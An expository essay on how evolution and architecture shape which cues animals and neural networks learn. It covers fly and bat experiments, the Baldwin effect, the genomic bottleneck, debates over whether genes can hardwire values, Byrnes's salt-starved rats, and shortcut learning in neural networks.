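A bias towards one cue is beneficial only when the cues differ in reliability. A bias towards smell can be useful even if the particular smell that signals danger changes every generation, as long as smell remains informative. If neither cue is reliable, learning is useless, and natural selection acts against it if it has any drawbacks.

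### Forty generations of flies

Dunlap and Stephens created these four environments for fruit flies, using quinine as the bitter chemical. Carter (2016) reports in *“Prepared learning” in bats* that ten populations evolved in each. In one environment, colour always indicated quinine and odour was correct half the time, no better than chance with two sites. The second reversed the cues' reliability. The cues were equally reliable in the third and equally unreliable in the fourth.

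After 40 generations, flies from populations in which only odour had been reliable were more sensitive to pairings of quinine with odour and less sensitive to pairings of quinine with colour. Flies from populations in which only colour had been reliable had the opposite bias. The loss of sensitivity is as important as the gain, because selection for better learning in general would not make flies worse at learning about colour.

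The experiment is direct evidence that selection can produce a learning bias, but it used only one outcome, quinine. The flies' bias could therefore reflect a higher salience for odour in general, an explanation that the crossed result rules out for Garcia's rats. Testing whether the bias was specific to quinine would require teaching the same flies about a different outcome. That is no longer possible because Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved flies during the pandemic shutdown.

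Wild bats show a similar pattern. Nectar-feeding bats can rely on location because flowers stay in one place, but insect-hunting bats cannot. Carter reports that the nectar-feeding bat *Glossophaga soricina* learns a rewarded location at once but needed more than 5,000 trials to choose the rewarded one of two shapes 85% of the time. An insect-eating Natterer's bat learned to associate a round bowl with food after accidentally sliding into one that held mealworms. When the biologist Björn Siemers later offered it the same bowl empty and a square bowl with about 250 live mealworms, it attacked the round bowl 20 times and the square one twice.

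The second result comes from a single bat, though other researchers later trained four more of the same species to use shapes. The experiments used different methods, and all used food as the outcome. Carter suggests also testing whether bats can learn that a location is a hiding place, which would show whether they prefer spatial cues in general or are specifically disposed to link places with food.

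### Selection for learning itself

An earlier experiment selected flies for learning without favouring one type of cue. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept eight selected and eight control populations. In each generation, 150 flies per population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two places to lay eggs, an orange medium and a pineapple one. In the selected populations' cages, one medium contained quinine for the first three hours, and the flies laid under 2% of their eggs on it during that time. Neither medium contained quinine for the remaining six hours. The next generation came only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the medium that had not contained quinine.

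The experimenters switched the quinine to the other fruit every generation. An inherited taste for orange would therefore have helped flies in one generation and harmed them in the next, so flies could do consistently well only by learning.

At first the flies' early experience had no detectable effect on where they later laid eggs. From about generation 15, the selected flies avoided the fruit that had been bitter, and the experiment continued to generation 51. Tests along the way showed what had changed:

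- Without training, selected and control flies had the same fruit preferences.
- A single 45-minute session with quinine was enough to change where the selected flies laid their eggs, while the controls needed three to five sessions. After seven sessions the two groups were equal.
- Three hours after training, the selected flies still avoided the fruit. The controls showed no effect after two.
- The selected flies also learned about apple and tomato, which their ancestors had not met in the experiment.

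The selected flies learned faster and forgot more slowly, and their improvement extended to new fruits. They did not simply find the fruits more noticeable, since both groups responded similarly to diluted juice. Of the two experiments, only Dunlap and Stephens's shows selection favouring one type of cue over another, because Mery and Kawecki's flies chose in complete darkness, where colour could not compete with smell or taste. Mery and Kawecki note that they cannot tell whether the improvement extends to other learning tasks.

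To change which association forms when two cues compete, evolution must alter the learning rate for one cue relative to the other. Speeding up learning about every cue equally does not change which cue wins.

Better performance can also hide a change in which cue an animal uses. *Experimental evolution, behavior and genetics* (Versace, 2015) describes rats that Robert Tryon selected for breeding only by whether they made few or many errors in a maze. Tests in 1933 found that the low-error rats typically used spatial strategies, such as turning left or right, while the high-error rats used visual ones, such as choosing between light and dark.

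General memory settings can also be selective, but they select by how often an event occurs. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, describe a memory that gains 1 unit each time an event occurs, loses 0.1 units a minute and becomes permanent at 4 units. An event that occurs every five minutes becomes permanent within 30 to 40 minutes, while one that occurs once an hour never does. If forgetting were ten times slower, the hourly event would become permanent after about eight hours. The animal would then learn rare but real connections, but it would also learn more coincidences.

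### When to inherit the answer

Learning is worthwhile only if it improves on a choice the animal could simply inherit. Let $q$ be the probability that the inherited choice is right, $r$ the probability that a learned choice is right, and $n$ the number of choices the animal makes after learning. Let $C$ be the cost of learning, including early mistakes, measured in correct choices. Learning pays when

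$$n(r-q) > C.$$

If learning raises an animal's accuracy from 80% to 90% but loses it the benefit of two correct choices, the animal gains overall only after more than 20 further choices. An animal that dies from its first mistake never makes up that loss, so natural selection favours a fixed response to deadly, unchanging dangers.

The doctoral thesis *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) reports a test of part of this reasoning on flies over 30 generations. The experiment varied how reliable experience was and how consistently the same action was best. As predicted, the combination of the two determined whether learning or non-learning evolved.

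A biased learner does well when the best action changes but the informative type of cue stays the same. If the informative cue also changes, a more open learner may do better. Suppose smell is reliable in half of all generations and colour in the other half. Flies that rely on smell succeed with probability 1 when smell is reliable and 0.5 when it isn't. Since reproductive success multiplies across generations, the right average is the geometric mean, $\sqrt{1 \times 0.5}$, or about 0.71. Flies that weigh both cues equally succeed with probability 0.75 in every generation, so their average is higher.

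Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that larvae from populations selected for learning competed less well than control larvae, even if they never learned anything. Adult flies that had to learn every day also became less fertile. Yet learning ability still evolved when Mery kept the environment constant across generations. An inherited preference takes time to reach its best value, and learning can partly compensate until it does.

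Selection for an unlearned preference can also bias what an animal learns from experience. *The Effects of Overshadowing in Drosophila melanogaster with Experimentally Evolved Preference* (Lee, 2022) tested flies whose ancestors had evolved different preferences for where to lay eggs. This history affected what the flies learned when two cues competed in a taste-aversion task.

### The Baldwin effect

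The Baldwin effect is the influence of learning within a lifetime on a population's genetic evolution. In the best-known version, animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive in a new environment, which gives selection time to act. If learning has disadvantages, selection then favours genes that make the behaviour easier to learn or partly innate. The effect does not require offspring to inherit what their parents learned. James Mark Baldwin and two other scientists proposed versions of it in 1896.

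Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated the effect in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each of 1,000 individuals had 20 connections, and only one setting of all 20 gave any advantage. If every connection were fixed at random, an individual would have about a one-in-a-million chance of having that setting. Hinton and Nowlan instead left about half the connections open and let each individual guess their settings up to 1,000 times. About 0.3% of the first generation had no connection fixed wrongly and could therefore find the right setting by guessing. Those with fewer open connections tended to find it sooner and left more offspring, so the population could evolve toward the right setting gradually.

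Learning can also slow evolution. If every animal can learn to behave well regardless of its genes, selection has little to act on. Mery observed both outcomes in flies and proposed that learning speeds evolution when it increases the differences in reproductive success between genotypes, and slows evolution when it reduces those differences. Later genetic models with more general assumptions also suggest that learning speeds evolution only under quite restricted conditions.

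### Neural networks selected for learning

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) apply selection to neural networks using a method they call evolutionary conditioning. They briefly train each network in a population by gradient descent, then score it. The best networks become parents, but their offspring inherit the parents' weights from before training, with some random noise added. Selection therefore favours starting weights from which a network learns well, even if it performs badly at first.

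In one task, a network had to balance a pole for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the conditioned networks lasted about 5 steps without further training, no better than untrained networks, which lasted about 7. Networks produced by ordinary gradient descent or a standard genetic algorithm lasted all 1,000. But the conditioned networks moved the pole consistently, and their moves matched those of the successful networks more often than chance would predict.

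The gain in learning speed came from another task, in which networks learned the attributes of plants and animals. Conditioning did not lower the networks' error before training, but it cut the number of passes through the data they needed to learn the task from 1,597 to 148. Ordinary networks learned to separate plants from animals before birds from fish, while conditioned networks learned these distinctions together.

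This tenfold gain was measured on the same small dataset used for selection, so it does not show that the networks would learn unfamiliar tasks faster. Every run from the final generation took exactly 148 passes, which suggests that they all started from the same evolved network. The method also takes a lot of computation, since training 100 networks for 100 passes each in every one of 4,000 generations requires 40 million passes. Midler and Pan Vazquez interpret the result as support for the Baldwin effect. It shows, more narrowly, that selection on performance after learning can produce faster learners, but the experiment did not compare how quickly evolution proceeds with and without learning.

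### The genomic bottleneck

In Midler and Pan Vazquez's simulations, offspring inherit every starting weight. A large animal's genome could not specify that much, as Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can store about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and identifying the target of each one among 100 billion neurons would take about 37 bits, for a total of 3.7 million billion bits. That is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for wiring the brain instead of specifying each connection.

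Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) built an artificial version of the genomic bottleneck in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. Every neuron in a large network has a short binary label. A much smaller network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the starting weight of the connection between them. For example, a layer that connects 784 inputs to 800 neurons has 627,200 weights. Ten-bit labels can distinguish the neurons on each side, so the small network needs 20 inputs to read two labels. With 30 hidden units and one output, it would have only 661 parameters, about 950 times fewer than the number of weights in the layer.

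Shuvaev and colleagues compressed the weights of several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, using a small network to generate the weights of each large one. Before any training, the large networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones. On complex problems, though not on simple ones, these starting weights also helped the networks learn new tasks and datasets, probably because a small network can reproduce regular patterns of connections but has no room for thousands of unrelated exceptions.

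Midler and Pan Vazquez object that this method passes learned weights from one generation to the next, which animals cannot do. This makes the method a weaker model of how evolution finds good starting weights, but it can still show how much useful structure fits into a small description. They make the same objection to Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, but it seems mistaken there because offspring inherit the open connections, not their parents' successful guesses.

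Neither network method directly tests which association forms when two cues predict an outcome equally well. Evolutionary conditioning made a whole task easier to learn, and the bottleneck preserved structure that was useful across tasks. To run an equivalent of the flies' experiment, researchers would make one type of input reliable throughout the evolutionary phase, train the evolved networks on examples in which both types predict the answer, and then test them on examples in which the two types predict different answers.

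## What a genome can specify about learned values

The genomic bottleneck limits how much wiring a genome can describe. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that the genome is also limited in what it can connect that wiring to. Genes can build a circuit that responds to light or to sugar on the tongue, but according to Turner they cannot build one that responds to the thought of death, because death is a learned concept and nothing fixes in advance which brain cells will encode it. If he is right, fear of death, love of family and anger at cheats must all grow out of learning and some simpler built-in signals.

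### Turner's argument

Turner starts from a problem in AI design. Suppose programmers want an AI to value trees. They might write a reward function that looks into the AI's internal model of the world and counts the trees there. But the model does not exist before training, and nobody knows which part of the network will represent trees, or in what form, so nobody can write the counting code in advance. Turner argues that a genome is in the same position with respect to the brain it helps to build:

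1. Concepts such as death form during life, probably in the cortex, whose detailed connections probably start out random.
2. The cells that come to encode a concept therefore differ unpredictably from person to person. Even the broad region that handles language varies.
3. A hardwired detector needs input from cells whose position is predictable before learning.
4. Genes therefore cannot hardwire a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death.
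5. Cells that carry raw sensations do have predictable positions. Genes could wire a detector for cute faces to the cells leaving the retina, for example, and have it trigger reward.

Turner concludes that genes specify fairly simple machinery: the layout of the brain, its learning rules, settings such as the learning rate in each region, and some reward circuits attached to the senses. People would have to learn the rest, including how to recognize that someone is running a scam or has higher status.

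Turner accepts that genes help shape every concept a person has, just as programmers shape a network's concepts by choosing its data and training method. But those choices don't let the programmers predict where in the network the concept of a tree will end up.

The premise most open to dispute is that the cortex starts out random. The genomic bottleneck does not establish this, since a compact rule could also produce regular wiring in predictable places. However, Turner's argument requires only that the positions be unpredictable, and a random start is the simplest way to make them so.

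Turner offers three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

- The genome overcame the problem, and AI designers can overcome it too.
- The genome overcame it in a way that designers cannot copy.
- The genome has no direct access to most of the interesting things people think about.

Turner favours the last and finds it encouraging for AI designers. Most people come to care about their families, and if their genes produce this without a detector for the concept of family, a designer might be able to instil values in an AI without such a detector too.

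Brains are partly predictable, which suggests a way around the problem. Edge-detecting cells form in a known part of the visual cortex, and the cells that detect shapes and then whole people might form in similar positions relative to them in everyone. Genes could then wire a detector to the place where the concept of a person usually forms. Turner responds that people born blind develop a very different arrangement of functional areas, so their detector would connect to the wrong cells and these people would lack whatever values it normally produces. Yet they care about other people, so either the detector does not exist or it is not an important cause of caring.

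This is a good argument against a detector at a fixed location, unless that detector is only one of several sufficient causes. It also doesn't rule out a detector that finds its target by what the cells do instead of where they are. Turner put the chance that evolution had produced any circuit for detecting thoughts about people below 4%. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner raised the estimate to about 8% but applied it to the broader claim that the genome has access to several interesting mental events. Turner lowered that estimate to 3% in August 2022.

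The last change came partly from a 1950s dispute about pecking in chicks. Konrad Lorenz considered the behaviour innate, but Daniel Lehrman cited research by Zing-Yang Kuo that traced it to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. Pecking is not a concept, so the case bears on Turner's claim only indirectly, as a warning that behaviour that looks hardwired can have a longer developmental history.

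### Imprinting and proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about neuroscience and AI, replied that evolution must have solved the problem many times, because every brain that learns has to connect its new concepts to older built-in behaviour. Cannell calls the solution proxy matching. Genes specify an innate circuit that detects a simple sensory sign of something important. During a critical period early in life, this crude detector fires at roughly the same times as a circuit the animal is learning. The brain uses this correlation to find the learned circuit and connect it to the built-in behaviour, and the learned circuit then takes over from the detector.

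Cannell's main example is imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick becomes attached to something it sees and starts following. The innate detector responds to something like a large moving object that stays nearby. That object is nearly always a parent, and once the chick has learned what its parent looks like, it follows only that bird. If the object is a person or a glider, the chick becomes attached to that instead.

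The learned detector can become more accurate than the crude one that trained it. Suppose the crude detector fires 90% of the time when the mother is in view and 10% of the time when she isn't. A predictor trained on it by the error-correcting rule settles near the average of its training signal, which is 0.9 with the mother in view and 0.1 without. A threshold of 0.5 then separates the two cases perfectly. This works only if the chick has cells that distinguish its mother from other things and the crude detector's errors are random. If a farmer is always nearby in place of the mother, the error is systematic, and the chick learns to detect the farmer just as accurately.

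Cannell doubts that averaging would be enough for harder concepts. A crude cat detector might also fire at dogs and stuffed animals, which the animal may not encounter until later. Cannell suggests that the learned detector responds only to things that resemble what the animal saw during the critical period, so it would not fire at a stuffed animal that first appears afterward. The crude detector must also lose its influence with age, or the animal would keep learning to follow other large moving things.

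In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says that proxy matching is very much on the right track. He has also suggested that the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, might compute the crude signal, and that part of the amygdala might learn to predict that signal from the detailed visual information in the cortex.

Turner replied that imprinting depends on things the chick can see, which the genome can already access. The difficult cases are concepts with no obvious sensory sign. Turner asked what crude detector could pick out the thought that someone is cheating, reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats, and could not think of a plausible one. Cannell proposed that complex emotions build on simpler ones. Jealousy, for instance, would first require attraction to a person. Innate responses to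 smiles, gaze and tone of voice would then help identify that person's attraction to someone else. Cannell argued that proxy matching also explains why people sometimes get angry at objects, and why relatives who grew up apart can find each other attractive. These explanations fit already known facts, but Cannell did not cite experiments that test them.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as access. Proxy matching connects a built-in behaviour to a learned concept without the genome ever specifying which cells encode the concept, and the quality of the connection depends on the animal's early surroundings. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope accepted that genes can guide learning through simple sensory signals, and was interested in the mechanism because designers might be able to copy it.

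Another commenter proposed picking out a concept by examples. Genes could in effect store a few images of trees and, once the brain had developed, connect to whichever cells responded most strongly to them. Death might be identified as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and makes a lion harmless. These examples would not have to define death exactly, and they would still work for someone who believes in ghosts. Turner accepted that this was possible in principle but thought it very unlikely to work in practice, partly because illness and harmlessness are learned concepts too. Pope added that children often have to learn from others that death is bad. People could also come to fear death without any special wiring, by realizing that they would lose everything they value.

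### Signals from inside the body

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, argued that Turner had started from the wrong point in evolutionary history. Organisms regulated their food intake and avoided danger long before any of them had a cortex. Evolution could connect the cortex to these older control circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, without having to locate the concept of food in the cortex. The cortex learns to predict hunger, nausea or a racing heart along with its other inputs, so its concepts become linked to these states as they form. Kulveit pointed out that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon produces some of the bodily response to danger.

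In mice that learned to avoid grape Kool-Aid, the malaise signal reactivated whichever amygdala cells had responded to the new flavour. This shows how a built-in signal can reach a learned representation without a fixed connection to cells that genes specify in advance.

Turner conceded that the original argument should have discussed these older circuits and expected that some of this happens. But Turner asked for evidence that the genome gains access to abstract concepts this way, and did not see how it would make love of family easier to specify. The argument from older circuits is convincing for food, illness and physical danger, which change the state of the body in characteristic ways. It is much less convincing for sunk costs (money or effort already spent, which people are reluctant to waste), because they have no characteristic bodily state.

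### The objection from heritability

Turner and Pope built shard theory partly on the inaccessibility argument. The theory holds that human values are collections of learned, context-dependent habits shaped by simple innate rewards. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller calls this a relatively blank-slate view and argues that behaviour genetics contradicts it.

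Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, found an average heritability of 49%. Miller cites about 40% for political values and lists studies that found heritable differences in religious belief, moral intuitions and food preferences. The home that siblings share usually accounts for little of the variation. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, which would be surprising if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and everything else came from experience.

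Heritability does not reveal how genes produce their effect, however. Suppose that everyone learns to fear death from experience of pain, and that the strength of the fear is $F = s + e$. Here $s$ is an inherited sensitivity to pain and $e$ is the effect of a person's own experiences. If the two vary independently and by the same amount, then

$$h^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}=\frac{1}{1+1}=0.5.$$

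The fear of death is then as heritable as the average trait, although no gene specifies a detector for the concept. If everyone instead had an identical hardwired detector for death, genes would explain none of the differences between people, and the heritability would be zero. Turner's real example was mathematical ability, which appears to be heritable but is unlikely to have a dedicated circuit because human ancestors had little use for it. Pope estimated that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values.

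Rising heritability is also compatible with their view, since inherited differences in what people find rewarding could keep steering them toward different experiences as they grow up. Twin studies usually compare people within one culture, so they cannot detect values that the culture teaches everyone.

Miller's other objection is that the argument proves too much. Genes build hearts and spines without information from an adult heart or spine. If they can do this without anyone understanding the process, it is unsafe to conclude that they cannot build a fear of death. One reply distinguished evolution from development. Selection can favour animals that avoid death, but the question is what it changes in the growing brain. Babies are born with a blink reflex because the same developmental steps produce it in everyone, but no such steps could produce a desire for dollar bills without experience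 of money. Miller also cited jumping spiders, which have extra eyes that detect predators behind them. The spiders fit Turner's view rather well, because they evolved a better sense and did not need a detector for the concept of death.

Miller's evidence is stronger against the claim that the cortex starts out random. Brain imaging and gene-expression studies have found genetic influences throughout the cortex, including on the connections between its regions. Turner could reply that these findings concern large-scale structure, while the argument needs only the fine connections to be random. A commenter suggested a more decisive test, looking for a gene whose only effect is to change how people think about something like seeking power. Such a gene would show that the genome has fine control over that concept, even if the mechanism is indirect. But it would be hard to show that the gene had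 no other effects.

### A learning part and a steering part

Turner's picture of the brain draws heavily on Byrnes, whose *Two subsystems* (revised in January 2026) divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains specific rules that the genome builds in, such as getting goosebumps when cold or finding food more rewarding when hungry.

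Some of these rules act without learning. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view often means a bird is attacking, and a circuit in the brainstem makes the mouse run. The visual cortex might also learn to recognize such shapes, but genes could not connect the cells that recognize them to the running circuit, because the location of those cells would be unpredictable. Byrnes argues that this is why brains process the same sensory information twice, which others have considered poor design.

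| Sense | Learning Subsystem | Steering Subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | visual cortex | superior colliculus |
| Taste | gustatory cortex | a nucleus in the medulla |
| Smell | piriform cortex, amygdala and other areas | a separate pathway from the nose |
| Smell in fruit flies | mushroom body | lateral horn |

The built-in detectors are crude. The one that draws people's attention to faces seems to respond to three dark blobs in a triangle. Byrnes thinks people may also innately like certain landscapes, but that the circuit responsible must be far too simple to recognize water or a tree, since the whole genome has only about 25,000 genes.

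The Steering Subsystem's other main task is to send rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. This would explain how similar learning machinery makes a squirrel good at storing nuts and a person good at gaining status. The telencephalon, which roughly corresponds to the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. Byrnes takes this trend as a sign that flexible behaviour depends on a large learning system.

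The variety of cells in each part of the brain is another kind of evidence. Genes can wire two neurons differently only if the neurons themselves differ in some way, so a hardwired region should need more distinct types of neuron than a region that learns its connections. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million cell nuclei from across the human brain by their gene activity and found especially high diversity among neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain, which include the brainstem. This fits Byrnes's division but does not show that connections in the cortex start out random.

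### How a hardwired circuit can respond to a thought

If the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to concepts, it needs another way to detect when an animal is thinking about the right thing before it can reward the thought. Byrnes proposes that small predictors, which the brain trains during life, provide this information.

Take a predictor for the taste of salt. Let $s$ be 1 when there is salt on the tongue and 0 otherwise, and let $x_k$ be the activity of cell $k$ in the cortex. Byrnes does not commit to an exact learning rule, but the error-correcting rule behind Rescorla-Wagner is enough to show the idea:

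$$\hat{s}=\sum_k w_k x_k,\qquad \Delta w_k=\eta\,x_k\,(s-\hat{s}).$$

Genes have to specify only where the salt signal $s$ comes in and where the prediction $\hat{s}$ goes out, and both positions are predictable. They don't need to specify which cells encode salt. If we shuffle the cells and start every weight at zero, each weight follows its cell, so the prediction on every trial is the same as it would be without the shuffle. The predictor learns to identify the concept by its correlation with the taste, as in proxy matching.

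Some of the cells active just before an animal tastes salt are also active when it expects or remembers salt. The prediction $\hat{s}$ therefore rises then too, and a hardwired circuit that receives it can respond to a thought. But if the predictor also learned during idle thoughts, when no salt follows, the error would be $-\hat{s}$ and the link between these cells and the prediction would gradually disappear. To prevent this, the brain would have to restrict learning to certain moments, or expecting salt would have to involve different activity from merely imagining it.

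### The salt-starved rats

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) describes Byrnes's main example, an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. The rats had never been short of salt. From time to time, a small lever came out of the cage wall and a sound played for eight seconds. Then the lever withdrew, and a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and soon treated the lever as bad. One pressed itself against the opposite wall to get away from it.

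The experimenters then injected the rats with two chemicals that make an animal feel severely short of salt. When the lever next appeared, without any salt water, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. Nothing pleasant had ever followed the lever, and the rats had never tasted salt when they needed it.

Byrnes's earlier account of the experiment, which the 2024 account has replaced, lists the explanations that the result rules out. The rats had not copied another animal. They were not showing an innate response to levers, because the experimenters had chosen an arbitrary signal for salt. They also could not have learned to approach the lever from past rewards. A learner that stores a single value for the lever, say −1, still stores −1 after the injection. A learner that plans ahead has the same problem if it knows its reward function only from past experience, because it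 has never learned that a shortage of salt reverses the value of the taste.

A predictor of salt combined with a hardwired rule explains the change. Suppose the lever's value is $\hat{s} \times g$, where $\hat{s}$ is the predictor's output and the Steering Subsystem sets $g$ to −1 normally and +1 when the body lacks salt. Training brings $\hat{s}$ for the lever close to 1. The injection changes $g$, so the lever's value goes from about −1 to about +1 at once, without any new learning about the lever.

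Byrnes considered other ways for the steering circuits to detect that a rat is thinking of salt. The brain might reward the cortex for sending a signal whenever salt is on the tongue, but the cortex could then learn to send the signal whenever the rat lacked salt, even if the rat was thinking about something else. A planner that could run its real reward function on imagined situations would also behave as the rats did. Byrnes doubts that brains can do this, because the real function depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and other physical processes that an animal cannot simulate.

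Rats in another experiment did not make the equivalent inference. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine let hungry rats press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They later made the rats thirsty but not hungry and tested them with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty.

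Byrnes suggests that timing explains the difference. The salt came the instant the lever withdrew, while the thirsty rats would have had to press, walk to a compartment and open a flap before they could drink. Predictions about specific bodily events may fade over even a few seconds and steps, while the general sense that something is good can span much longer delays. In a related result that supports this, rats that had learned to press a lever for food when hungry still pressed it often when full, but seldom went on to open the flap. The change in hunger immediately affected the action closest to the food, but affected the earlier one only after further experience.

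Byrnes's theory accounts for both experiments, but neither measured the predictors. If the theory is right, the genome can influence thoughts only to a limited extent. A built-in rule about salt can affect how a rat responds to a lever it has just learned about, but only if the salt will arrive almost immediately.

### What a designer inherits from the argument

Most of Turner's premises also apply to a designer who trains a network from random starting weights. The network's concepts will form in places that nobody can predict, so code written beforehand cannot read them. The designer can write fixed rules only for things with a known position, such as pixels, words, sensor readings and the reward signal.

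The genome's limit on size does not apply to AI designers. A genome may have room only for a detector of three dark blobs, but a designer can use a detector of any size, including another trained network. The argument from blindness applies to genes because they cannot inspect the particular brain they have built. It does not apply to a designer, who can pause training and search each new network for a concept such as that of a tree. If the designer starts with a network that has already been trained, many of the concepts can be found before the new training begins.

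Trained predictors carry over to AI most directly, and Byrnes has suggested using one to reward an AI for having certain thoughts. The designer would have to supply a signal that accompanies the intended concept in training, as the taste of salt accompanies the thought of it. Like a chick that follows a farmer, the predictor can learn the wrong thing, because it learns whatever went with the signal. A species can survive if some chicks follow the wrong thing, and natural selection had many generations to adjust the signals. Turner points out that people building a very capable AI may get only a few attempts.

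## Which cue a neural network learns when several predict the outcome

During training, several cues often predict the same outcome. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) discuss a thought experiment about a neural network that studies a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. The network could get perfect results on the book by learning either to play chess or to follow the arrows. A network typically learns to follow the arrows, which doesn't help it in a new game. The arrow is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the outcome in training but not in the situations that matter later.

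### How architecture makes some cues easier

Networks that process images usually contain convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and use the same weights at every position. This weight sharing lets the network recognize a beak anywhere after learning it in one place, but it also favours cues that cover a lot of the image. Suppose grass appears at three positions in each picture of a land bird and a beak at only one, and the network adds up each filter's responses. Grass then has scale 3 and the beak has scale 1, so grass gains strength nine times as fast as the beak. Without weight sharing, grass would have three separate weights, each learning at the same rate as the beak's weight, so grass would gain strength only three times as fast.

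Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested how an object's size affects a network's reliance on its colour in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They used images of a circle and a square, and each shape's colour predicted the label 90% of the time. A standard convolutional network, ResNet-18, relied more on the circle as it grew relative to the square. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle even if its colour predicted the label less reliably.

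Transformers, the networks behind language models, use attention layers, which compute for each word a weighted average of information from other words. The weights depend on what those words are. A network that starts with small random parameters attends to all the words about equally, so the average mostly reflects which words are present and how often. The network can therefore use word counts from the first training step, but it can use a cue that depends on how words relate to each other only after it has learned where to attend. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) makes a similar distinction for transformers that judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. Word counts are directly accessible to the model, but recovering the shape of the graph that connects the rules takes further computation. In the original dataset, both correlated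 strongly with the right answer, so a model could score well without following the logic.

Researchers can measure how easily each cue can be read from a network before training it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, showed untrained image networks objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, and used a linear classifier to try to read each attribute from the upper layers. Colour was easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They also trained networks on images in which two of the attributes predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented colour better than shape and shape better than texture, the same order as before training. Sometimes the less well represented attribute became harder to read than in the untrained network.

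This order does not hold for all image networks. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classify mainly by texture, while people rely on shape. Training can also change the order quickly. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) compared how networks represented a given object and three unfamiliar ones, which matched it in colour, shape or texture. In an untrained convolutional network, the most similar object was the colour match 42% of the time, the shape match 38% and the texture match 20%. After the network had learned eight categories defined by shape, from only six examples of each, it was the shape match 75% of the time. Networks could acquire a colour bias from even less data.

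Networks also tend to fit simple functions before complicated ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) summarizes experiments in which networks learned slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The simplest function gives the same answer to every input. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues proved that linear networks with an adjustable constant first learn to give the average answer to every input. They observed the same early phase in convolutional networks and in people who learned a similar task over three days.

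### The kernel account

A training step on one example also changes the network's output on other examples. The neural tangent kernel is a table of these influences. Its entry for examples $a$ and $b$ is the dot product of two gradients, $K(a,b)=\nabla f(a)\cdot\nabla f(b)$, each of which describes how the output on that example changes with the weights. In a very wide network the table hardly changes during training, and learning by squared error then splits into independent parts. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the standard result

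$$\langle v_i,\; y-f(t)\rangle = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i,\; y\rangle .$$

Here $y$ lists the correct outputs for all the training examples and $f(t)$ lists the network's outputs at time $t$. Each direction $v_i$ is a pattern across the examples, such as "high for pictures with grass, low for pictures with water". Its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the examples in the pattern reinforce each other. The error along each direction shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the learning rate times the eigenvalue, so the network learns the directions with large eigenvalues first.

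If the two cues, with scales 3 and 1, vary independently and both affect the outcome, the eigenvalues averaged over the examples are the squared scales, 9 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.05, ten units of training leave $e^{-4.5}$, or about 1%, of the error for the strong cue and $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, for the weak one. Longer training would let the weak cue catch up. But if the cues always occur together, there is only one direction to learn, with an eigenvalue of 10, and training ends at the split of 0.9 and 0.1.

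Lim and colleagues show that a dominant cue can keep its advantage after training has converged, even when some examples contradict it. Suppose 90% of the examples follow the shortcut, in two clusters of 45% each, and the rest contradict it, in two clusters of 5%. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and a distance of 1 from the origin, the best linear fit gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

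$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2+\pi_k},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters. With $\sigma^2=0.2$, the weights are 0.69 for the large clusters and 0.2 for the small ones. With no variance, both are 1. In noisy data, then, it takes many examples to make a direction worth using.

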